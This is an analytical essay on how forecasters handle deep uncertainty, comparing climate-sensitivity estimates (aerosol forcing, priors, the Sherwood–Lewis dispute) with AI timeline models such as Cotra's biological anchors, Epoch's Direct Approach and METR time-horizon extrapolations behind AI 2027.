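Most of the difficulty comes from aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and affect clouds. Many of them come from burning fuel. They have offset some of the greenhouse warming, but nobody knows precisely how much. In a made-up example, doubled carbon dioxide gives a forcing of 4, the world has warmed by 1°C, the forcing apart from aerosols is 3, and the heat uptake is 0.7.

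| Aerosol cooling (watts per square metre) | Forcing so far minus heat uptake | Implied sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 13.3 |

Each step in the table adds the same amount of aerosol cooling, but the implied sensitivity rises by more each time because the divisor is approaching zero. Uncertainty about ocean heat uptake has a similar but smaller effect. With aerosol cooling at 1.0, increasing the heat uptake from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 2.7 to 3.6°C. Roe and Armour (2011) point out that the warming itself is fairly well known. The long upper tail comes from uncertainty in the forcing, since the observations don't rule out that the warming happened with little or no net forcing.

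The choice of aerosol figures can therefore decide the result. A large 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity by Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues gave a 16% chance to aerosol cooling stronger than 2.0. *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”* (Lewis, 2025) reports that the assessment's 90% range from historical warming alone was 1.9 to 14.4°C, before any correction for where the warming occurred. Another group, which gave less weight to very strong aerosol cooling, got 1.3 to 3.1°C.

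When the evidence is this weak, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Sherwood and colleagues also tried a flat prior, which treated every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C as equally probable, and with the historical evidence alone they got a median of 8.5°C. Lewis used the same inputs but chose a prior designed to add as little information as possible and corrected what he considered a calculation error. He got a median of 4.2°C. Several studies behind the IPCC's 2007 report had also used flat priors, which, according to Lewis, greatly exaggerated the chance of very high values.

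The geography of the warming also makes sensitivity harder to estimate. Using only the decades since the 1970s reduces the aerosol uncertainty, because aerosol cooling changed relatively little worldwide over that period. Climate models with high sensitivities tend to warm too fast over these decades, which seems to be evidence against high values. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) began by repeating this argument in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*. From the observed warming of 0.18°C per decade between 1981 and 2014, they obtained a sensitivity of 2.7°C, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 3.9°C.

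In the observed record, the western tropical Pacific warmed strongly, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. Warming triggers the strongest amplifying feedbacks in the regions that cooled. The models generally fail to reproduce this pattern and warm too evenly. Armour and colleagues ran only the atmospheres of eight models, feeding in the observed sea temperatures. The models then behaved as if their sensitivity averaged 2.1°C, although some have a much higher long-run sensitivity. With this correction, all eight would have warmed at about the observed rate.

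If models with low and high sensitivities would all have produced roughly the observed warming, measuring that warming does little to distinguish them. Armour and colleagues checked the result with a simpler climate model and with a full model that they pushed towards the observed ocean pattern, and both supported it. An earlier study by Kate Marvel and colleagues, which Hausfather describes, had tested the method on models whose sensitivity was known. The models' average sensitivity was 3.1°C, but the usual calculation gave 2.3°C from their simulated history and 1.8°C when the models used observed sea temperatures.

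This weakness is the best single explanation of why decades of careful temperature measurements did so little to the top of the range.

### Combining three lines of evidence

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. James Annan argued in a blog post, *Climate sensitivity is 3C* (2006), that earlier studies had each used only part of the data and that Bayes' theorem required combining all the evidence. When he and Julia Hargreaves did so, they got a much narrower range than any single line of evidence had given. The IPCC's ranges nevertheless stayed wide in 2007 and 2013. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 assessment, says it was difficult to combine the lines credibly while allowing for assumptions they might share, so the wide ranges may not reflect the failure to combine evidence that psychologists saw in the poker-chip experiments.

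Sherwood and colleagues used three lines of evidence:

- studies of individual feedbacks, such as those from clouds and water vapour;
- the warming since the 19th century;
- the climates of the distant past, chiefly the last ice age about 20,000 years ago and a warm period about 3 million years ago.

They connected all three lines of evidence to one simple model of the Earth's energy balance. For each possible sensitivity, they calculated the probability of each line of evidence, multiplied the probabilities together and applied a prior. The model included uncertainties the lines might share and a correction for the pattern of ocean warming.

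Multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence is valid only if the lines are independent, given the sensitivity and whatever else the model includes. Suppose each of three lines alone makes 5°C a third as probable as 3°C. No single line comes close to ruling out 5°C, but together they make it 1/27 as probable as 3°C. If all three rested on the same mistaken assumption, they would count as one line, and 5°C would still be a third as probable as 3°C.

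Combining estimates narrows a range less when the estimates share an error. In a made-up example, three estimates of f each have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Under the feedback formula, one estimate alone gives an 80% range for S of 2.3 to 6.5°C. All three together give 2.7 to 4.7°C if they are independent, but 2.5 to 5.6°C if half the variance of each comes from a shared error.

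The assessment's main result was a median of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. Sherwood and colleagues then changed their assumptions to test how much the result depended on them, and gave a more cautious 66% range of 2.3 to 4.5°C. Hausfather reports that leaving out any one of the three lines of evidence widened the range no further than that. This is reassuring about errors confined to one line, but leaving a line out doesn't test for an error that the other two share.

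The IPCC's 2021 range was close to this result, but the IPCC didn't combine the evidence in a formal calculation, and for the upper end it relied heavily on the warming since the 1970s. Armour and colleagues conclude that the IPCC's upper limit is therefore less well supported than it appeared in 2021. Their finding doesn't affect the Sherwood assessment, which did not use the argument from warming since the 1970s. Its upper limit depends mostly on evidence from past climates and on studies of individual feedbacks.

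### The dispute over a lower range

Nicholas Lewis reworked the assessment in 2022, using nearly the same equations, and got a much lower answer.

| Estimate | Median (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.16 | 1.75 to 2.7 | 1.55 to 3.2 |

The two 66% ranges barely overlap. Sherwood and colleagues gave a 5% chance to a sensitivity below 2.3°C, and Lewis put it above 50%.

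Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, doubted that anyone had narrowed the range since 2020. They described the "errors" Lewis claimed to have found as differences of opinion about methods and priors. In their view, his lower range came from using evidence selectively, above all by rejecting a large effect of the ocean warming pattern and assuming weaker aerosol cooling. They also argued that the newer studies left out important uncertainties about model structure.

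In his 2025 comment, Lewis answered by listing how each group of changes had moved the median.

| Change, in the order Lewis made them | Median afterwards (°C) |
|---|---|
| Different prior and corrected probability calculation | 3.23 |
| Consistent figures for the forcing from doubled CO₂ | 2.82 |
| IPCC updates for past warming and forcing other than aerosols | 2.64 |
| Revised temperature and forcing for the last ice age | 2.51 |
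| Revised figures for the warm period 3 million years ago | 2.36 |
| Weaker cloud feedback and a small related change | 2.19 |
| Weaker aerosol cooling and ocean pattern effect | 2.16 |

This answers the main charge well. The two changes that Sherwood and Forest singled out lowered the median by only 0.03°C and the top of the 90% range by 0.1°C, because the historical evidence was already too weak for revisions to it to make much difference. The prior wasn't responsible for the reduction either, since the change in the first row raised the median slightly. Lewis's largest change addressed a mismatch in how Sherwood and colleagues had estimated the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which he says made two of the three lines of evidence give estimates about 16% too high.

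His other choices are easier to dispute. For the ice age he adopted a smaller cooling than two recent studies had found, arguing that their method let climate models bias the result. He also accepts that his weaker cloud feedback is uncertain. Restoring the original figures for clouds, aerosols and the ocean pattern would bring his median back to about 2.3°C and the top of his 90% range to about 3.6°C. All six revisions to the data lowered the estimate. Each may be correct, but an analyst who chooses which inputs to revise can drift towards an expected answer without noticing. So can a large group whose result is close to the existing consensus.

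When two analyses with nearly the same equations disagree this much, each one's stated range probably leaves out some uncertainty. Giving them equal weight would produce a 66% range of roughly 2.0 to 3.5°C, which is wider than either analysis's own range.

The two camps also draw opposite conclusions from the same failure of the models. Armour and colleagues think the cool eastern Pacific has temporarily held back global warming. If it starts to warm as the models predict, the amplifying feedbacks will strengthen, so a high sensitivity remains compatible with the record. Lewis cites studies suggesting that the models' long-run warming pattern may be wrong. In that case the feedbacks would not strengthen as expected, and most published estimates, including those based on cloud studies, would be too high. Lines of evidence that the calculations treat as largely separate would then share the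 same error.

More years of observation may not settle the matter quickly. Rapid warming in the eastern Pacific would support the models, but continued cooling would be ambiguous, because Lewis himself accepts that the predicted change could arrive decades or even a century late.

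## Forecasting advanced AI from the computing power it would need

Forecasters who use computing power to estimate when advanced AI will arrive have to guess how much is enough, and nobody can observe that threshold before a developer crosses it. Climate scientists are better off because they can already measure part of the warming they are trying to predict.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report is the best-known forecast of this kind. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, and released it in September 2020 with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

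Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra's threshold is the number of FLOP developers would need to train a transformative model using 2020's algorithms.

### Six anchors for one threshold

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing a brain. There are several possible answers, which she called anchors. The table is based on *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI.

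| Anchor | What it assumes a transformative model needs | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from episodes of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 35%, shared with long horizon |
| Genome | A brain's speed, with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
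| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | Shared with short horizon |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. To calculate them, she first estimated the brain's speed in FLOP per second. She then estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a neural network of that speed would normally have, and how many training examples that many parameters would require. Finally, she multiplied by the length of each example, which she called the effective horizon. This is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has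 made it better or worse. About a second is enough for predicting the next word, but running a research project might require months. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone covers nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

David Roodman's April 2020 review, summarized in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, mainly criticized how Cotra merged the anchors. A commenter on the summary raised the alternative of weighting estimates by their precision, which would give a much narrower range. For example, if two hypothetical anchors were at 10³⁰ and 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, averaging the distributions, as Cotra did, would give a standard deviation of 3.6 orders, while precision weighting would give 1.4. But precision weighting suits independent measurements of one quantity, and Cotra's anchors are rival theories.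 If at most one of them is right, averaging is the better choice, and the range should stay wide until evidence counts against particular anchors.

### From FLOP to dates

Cotra used three trends to convert the threshold into dates. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Finally, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

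Together these trends determine how fast effective compute grows, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. From 2025 it would grow about 2.5-fold a year, so each order of magnitude would take roughly two and a half years. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Growth at that rate would take more than 30 years to cover the difference, and longer if it slowed on reaching any of the limits.

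Cotra's model put the 10th percentile at 2031, the median at 2052 and the 90th percentile after 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast for advanced AI to 2040. The date by which she saw a 10% chance moved from about 2032 to 2026, and the date for 60% moved from about 2064 to 2050, so the span between them shrank from 32 years to 24.

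The one definite thing she had learned about the inputs was that computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold correction makes every date about two and a half years earlier, which is a quarter of the change in her median. She also expected spending and research to speed up once AI became profitable and began to automate research, but this was more an improvement to her model of the inputs than a new measurement.

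The changes she ranked as most important concerned the threshold for a transformative model, and they came mostly from further thought. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. The lower threshold also made long training horizons seem less necessary. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She no longer thought the first such models would need to, though she reported little new evidence that this efficiency had become easier to achieve.

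Experimental results can also change the estimated threshold, but whether they raise or lower it depends on the model. In 2020 Cotra assumed that the data a network needs grows as the 0.8 power of its size. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla suggested that the two should grow in proportion, so a network 1,000 times larger would need 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times. Cotra took this as a reason to expect later dates. Some readers objected that developers had learned from Chinchilla how to get better performance from the same computation, which should make the dates earlier. One commenter reconciled the two views by arguing that forecasters should expect to need more data if they fix the network's size at that of a brain, but less computation if they fix the level of performance.

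Cotra also admitted that she had an incentive to revise too little, since a bigger change would make her earlier judgment look worse. But she also felt pressure to revise too much, because most of her social circle believed in short timelines and she had constantly heard for two years that hers were too long.

### Evidence from non-arrival

Every year without transformative AI is also weak evidence about the threshold. Suppose, for example, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The arrival date is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 12 years, with an 80% range of 1.2 to 10.8 years from the start and a mean of 6 years.

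Suppose three years pass and the AI does not arrive. If the threshold had been in the first three orders of magnitude, the AI would have arrived already, so the probability of those values drops to zero. If the threshold is any higher, the AI was certain not to arrive in that time. Bayes' rule therefore divides the probability of every higher value by 0.75, the chance of non-arrival that the forecaster gave at the start. Thresholds 4 and 11 orders of magnitude above the starting level were equally probable before and remain equally probable.

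The remaining dates are spread evenly from year 3 to year 12. After t years, the 10th percentile is t + 0.1 × (12 − t), the 90th is 12 − 0.1 × (12 − t), and the mean is (12 + t)/2.

| Years without arrival | 80% range (years from the start) | Mean date | Average wait still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 to 10.8 | 6 | 6 years |
| 3 | 3.9 to 11.1 | 7.5 | 4.5 years |
| 6 | 6.6 to 11.4 | 9 | 3 years |
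| 9 | 9.3 to 11.7 | 10.5 | 1.5 years |

Each year, the early end of the range moves 0.9 years later and the late end only 0.1. The mean moves half a year later, so a forecaster who updates perfectly will keep postponing the expected date. Critics may see this as making excuses, but the expected wait gets half a year shorter each year.

Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI only an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, so reaching 2030 without it should change the forecast even less. In that case, the chance of arrival before 2050 should fall from 47% to 42%.

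The late end of Cotra's range also depends on how long the inputs keep growing. Her 2022 figures gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040 but only 10% for the following decade, and several readers found this drop strangely steep. Cotra replied that the rapid growth in spending can't last if it doesn't produce transformative AI. Once spending slows, computing power passes fewer of the possible thresholds each year, so a year without transformative AI rules out fewer of them.

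### Partial successes

A system that does part of the work of a transformative model could be much better evidence, but only if the forecaster's framework specifies how far that system is from the threshold. Cotra's 2020 framework didn't specify this. It tied the threshold to estimates of the brain, so she was unsure what it implied about near-term progress. When AI systems beat forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks, she took this as a reason for somewhat earlier dates but couldn't work out how much earlier.

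Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, includes an intermediate milestone at which AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at that milestone.

Suppose the 12-order illustration included such a milestone exactly four orders below the threshold. If the forecaster knew only that advanced AI had not arrived after three years, the 80% range would be 3.9 to 11.1 years from the start. If the milestone had not appeared by then either, the threshold would have to be more than seven orders from the start, and the range would be 7.5 to 11.5 years. If the milestone appeared in year 3, the forecast would be year 7, or years 6 to 8 if the forecaster had an 80% range of three to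 five orders for the gap instead of an exact figure.

This extra precision depends entirely on the assumed gap. If the true gap were seven orders of magnitude, the forecast made in year 3 would be three years too early, despite its narrow range. Someone also has to decide when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and reasonable people could disagree about that for years.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

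In 2023, Epoch AI published a forecast that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. Its "Direct Approach" uses scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting text as its developers use more parameters and data. The better a model imitates an expert, the more of its output a judge has to read to tell the two apart. Epoch assumed that AI would become transformative around the point where judges couldn't distinguish its scientific work from that of human scientists.

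The key parameter is how much text the judge should need. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Epoch polled its staff with that length as a reference point and arrived at an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

Under the scaling law, a 111-fold difference in the length of text becomes a much larger difference in computation. With the values Epoch used, and with parameters and data in the best proportion, the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to computation to the power of −0.15. The amount of text an ideal judge needs is inversely proportional to that error, so doubling the text takes about 90 times as much computation. Going from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens takes about 13 orders of magnitude more, the same as the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Epoch then compressed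 its distribution to five-sevenths of its width, on the grounds that the method gives an upper bound. This compression would reduce the 13 orders to about nine and a half.

Epoch also explicitly adjusted its threshold estimate because training runs had already reached about 10²⁵ FLOP without producing transformative AI. It treated arrival as a chance event that becomes more likely with larger training runs, so a single year without arrival at a given scale is only partial evidence against thresholds near that scale. The illustration, by contrast, completely rules out thresholds below the level already reached.

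The resulting forecast had a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030. Ruling out arrival by 2025, which had a 10% probability, lowers that chance to 52% and hardly moves the late end of the range.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, attacked Cotra's report in 2021. He argued that people build things differently from how nature does, so the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much AI will need. He also expected somebody to discover a new approach to AI that a steady trend in algorithmic progress could not capture. He summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false" in his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

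He also charged that such estimates always put advanced AI about 30 years away. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander paraphrases him as predicting that someone will still publish a 30-year estimate two years before AI ends the world. Alexander also paraphrases Open Philanthropy's reply that its method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too, which would mean the forecast date isn't simply moving back as time passes.

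A forecast wouldn't normally stay 30 years away just because advanced AI hasn't arrived yet. For the median wait to stay at 30 years, the forecaster would have to assign the same chance of arrival to every year, about 2.3%, however much computing power had grown. Cotra's median forecast went from 30 years away to 18 years away within two years.

But repeating the report's method in later years could push its forecast back. To estimate a neural network's computing needs from the brain's, Cotra estimated that 2020's algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph points out, in a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), that she drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with the state of AI algorithms and would have given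 a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Someone using the same method in 2030 might therefore get the same computing requirement and apply it to 2030's algorithms. That would ignore ten years of algorithmic progress, which is a factor of 16 even if efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date. This defence answers part of the criticism. Training one enormous model with 2020's methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and a better approach would bring the date forward, so the estimate could still work as a loose upper limit. The defence is weaker for the median, which was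 the number most people quoted.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2025 post called biological anchors the worst way of forecasting AI except for all the others. The commenter conceded that there is little support for the premise that human designs fall short of natural ones by about the same factor in every field. More comparisons, including some with machines from 1950 or 2000, would help to test this premise. If the shortfall differed widely between fields, Cotra's adjustment would lose its justification.

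### Checking the inputs against what happened

The inputs are easier to check than the threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for developers also training their models for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

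Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That amount had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimize for it directly, and she acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander says that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Even without her downward adjustment, the AlexNet figure implied an improvement of only 68% a year.

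At the growth rate Cotra expected, effective compute would have risen from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to about 6 × 10²⁵ in the five years to 2025. It actually reached about 10²⁸, the median of the lifetime anchor. The absence of transformative AI at that level is evidence against roughly half of the lifetime anchor, which had 5% of the weight, and against the lowest parts of the other anchors. Despite this faster growth, forecasters have therefore learned very little from that absence about how much compute transformative AI requires.

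However, the faster growth makes the forecast dates much earlier. The median of the medium-horizon anchor is a little over six orders of magnitude above 10²⁸ FLOP. Reaching it would take about 16 years at 2.5-fold growth a year but only about six at 10.7-fold, if growth that fast could continue. Faster growth also narrows the range in years. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in 12 orders of magnitude, the 80% range would be about 17 years wide at 3.6-fold growth and 9 years wide at 10.7-fold. As in the earlier example of a waiting time with two unknowns, better knowledge of one input can change the range while the other stays just as uncertain.

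Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's figures, but Crox changed the threshold as well as the inputs. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the threshold in Davidson's framework from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That estimate is a rough judgment that would be hard to verify, and much of the result depends on it.

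Alexander also argues that recent systems have ruled out the anchor with the shortest horizon, because they can already do most tasks that take people seconds but have not transformed the world. This seems premature, because the anchor concerns the length of the episodes a model must learn from, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. The anchor's median of 10³² FLOP is also still about 10,000 times the 2025 level. Alexander partly agrees with Yudkowsky's criticism. He notes that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026, but thinks Yudkowsky had reason to expect earlier dates, since either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or people would find something better.

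Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, had noticed that the report used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation, which he thought made the model overconfident. The model's range already ran past 2100, but a distribution for algorithmic progress that included threefold improvement a year would have put more probability on early dates. The first few years of data could then have narrowed that part of the uncertainty, because researchers can measure algorithmic progress long before anyone crosses the threshold.

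## Forecasting automated coding from the length of tasks AI completes

Since 2025, several forecasters have used what AI systems can already do to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Their measure is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. The forecasters extrapolate the horizon's past growth until it seems long enough for AI to take over the programming at an AI company. They can measure progress more directly than Cotra could in 2020, but they still have to guess how long a horizon is enough.

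### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses about 230 tasks that would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. It times people as they do the tasks, or estimates the time if nobody has completed one. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

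Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

### The April 2025 model

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every cognitive task during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly left the dates alone.

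The model behind the scenario predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave separate estimates of the main inputs in *Timelines Forecast*. Brackets show 80% ranges.

| Input | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
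| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Required horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 working years) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they keep the same pace | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |

The doubling time was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months suggested by a few data points since 2024. Lifland's required horizon is long partly because he thought METR's scale overstates AI's abilities. He estimated that a superhuman coder would need to handle real work that takes the best and most motivated people six months. He converted this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks and testers differ from those at an AI company.

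The model then allows about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and about one month for the lead of companies' internal models over their public ones. It also shortens the estimated time because AI systems should speed up AI research in the meantime. Lifland's median was 2027, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2039, and Jurkovic's was also 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2033.

Lifland and Jurkovic also built a second model, which starts from the date when AI is predicted to match the best people on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross several gaps between those tasks and real work, such as managing large codebases or working without outside feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Estimates for some gaps differed widely. For learning to work without outside feedback, Jurkovic estimated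 three months, Lifland six, and two professional forecasters 18.

### How much the required horizon matters

Suppose an AI system has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and a forecaster is certain of both figures. If automated coding requires a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, the AI needs 3.4 more doublings, which will take 14 months. If it requires ten working years, or 20,000 hours, the AI needs 10.3 doublings, which will take 41 months. Uncertainty about the requirement alone makes the forecast 27 months wide. At the top of Lifland's range, 1,200 years, the wait would be 69 months.

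Forecasters learn little about the requirement from the horizon's growth, just as better data on one unknown in the waiting-time example left the other as uncertain as before. If an AI with an 80% horizon of 16 hours were still not a superhuman coder, forecasters could rule out every requirement below 16 hours. But Lifland had given those requirements only about a 3% chance, and Jurkovic 10%. Lifland's estimate of the requirement should therefore hardly change, even though the horizon would have doubled six times since April 2025.

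### A curve that reaches infinity

If doublings get faster, the model makes each one take 10% less time than the last. Starting from 4.5 months, the second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total can't exceed 45 months, however large n is. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of ten working years from two starting points.

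| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time with constant doublings | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be useless, but on the accelerating curve it would reach a horizon of ten working years only eight months later than an AI that starts at 15 minutes.

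In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the curve reaches infinity after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the rate of shortening, here 4.5/0.1. Neither the starting horizon nor the required one affects that date. For 2030, the formula gives a meaningless complex number, because the curve reaches infinity before then. Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% rate of shortening as exact, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

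The curve also makes the required horizon matter much less. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's range for the requirement puts arrival 42 to 104 months away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same range puts arrival 28 to 41 months away. But evidence about the doubling time still has its full effect, because a range of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling puts the infinity point anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

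A Reddit user tested the full model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. titotal reports that the most common arrival date was still mid-2026 and the median was 2035. With constant doublings every 4.5 months, the extra 36 doublings would take more than 13 years. The median moved only about eight years because 45% of Lifland's simulations used the accelerating curve, which limited the delay in all of those simulations.

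Lifland conceded that the model probably behaved wrongly with such a low start. He said he would have given rapid acceleration a much lower chance if AI had been starting from a lower horizon, so his growth assumption depended on the actual starting point. This is a reasonable defence of the original forecast, because nobody believed in a 15-nanosecond start. But it also means that forecasters can't get a new date just by entering next year's horizon into the model. They have to reassess the growth assumption each time, and the result depends heavily on that judgment.

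### Whether doublings should get faster

Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration mainly because METR's data showed faster growth since 2024 and because, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the step from one month to two would take AI about 60% as long as the step from one day to two.

titotal found both reasons weak. The recent speed-up could be a one-time gain from a new kind of training, or a move to a faster but constant rate. Long tasks may also be especially hard for AI systems, which learn from examples, because fewer examples and tutorials exist for a year-long project than for a short one. Lifland withdrew a further argument, about shorter delays between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it more likely pointed the other way.

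The AI Futures Project defends accelerating growth in the AI's horizon with a toy model of how people and AI systems improve their work over time. In a version with made-up numbers, a person's score on a task rises by one point for every hour of work. An AI starts with four points because it knows more, but gains only half a point an hour. The person catches up after eight hours, so the AI's horizon is eight hours. If the AI gained 0.9 points an hour, the person would need 40 hours to catch up, and at 0.99 points, 400 hours. At one point an hour, the person would never catch up, so the horizon would be infinite. In this model, steady improvement in the AI's hourly gain therefore makes its horizon grow faster and faster.

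One reader objected that no finite system can have an infinite horizon. A programmer might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and the trend could pass that level without speeding up. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon only means the AI can do things people couldn't do in any amount of time. The authors accepted that a constant doubling time with a lower required horizon was a reasonable alternative. The disagreement is partly about how to define the scale, so more measurements may not resolve it.

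The two kinds of growth would be hard to distinguish even with good measurements. Suppose the horizon goes from 15 minutes to 16 hours in 21 months. Six constant doublings of 3.5 months fit this as well as six doublings that start at 4.5 months and each take 10% less time than the one before. The constant curve would reach ten working years 36 months later, and the accelerating curve 16 months later. During the first 21 months, the two curves never differ by more than about 40%, which is within METR's measurement error.

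### How the range changed in May 2025

In May 2025, Lifland revised both models in response to feedback.

| Lifland's model | April 2025: median (80% range) | May 2025: median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2029 (2026 to 2052) |
| Research tasks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to 2095) |

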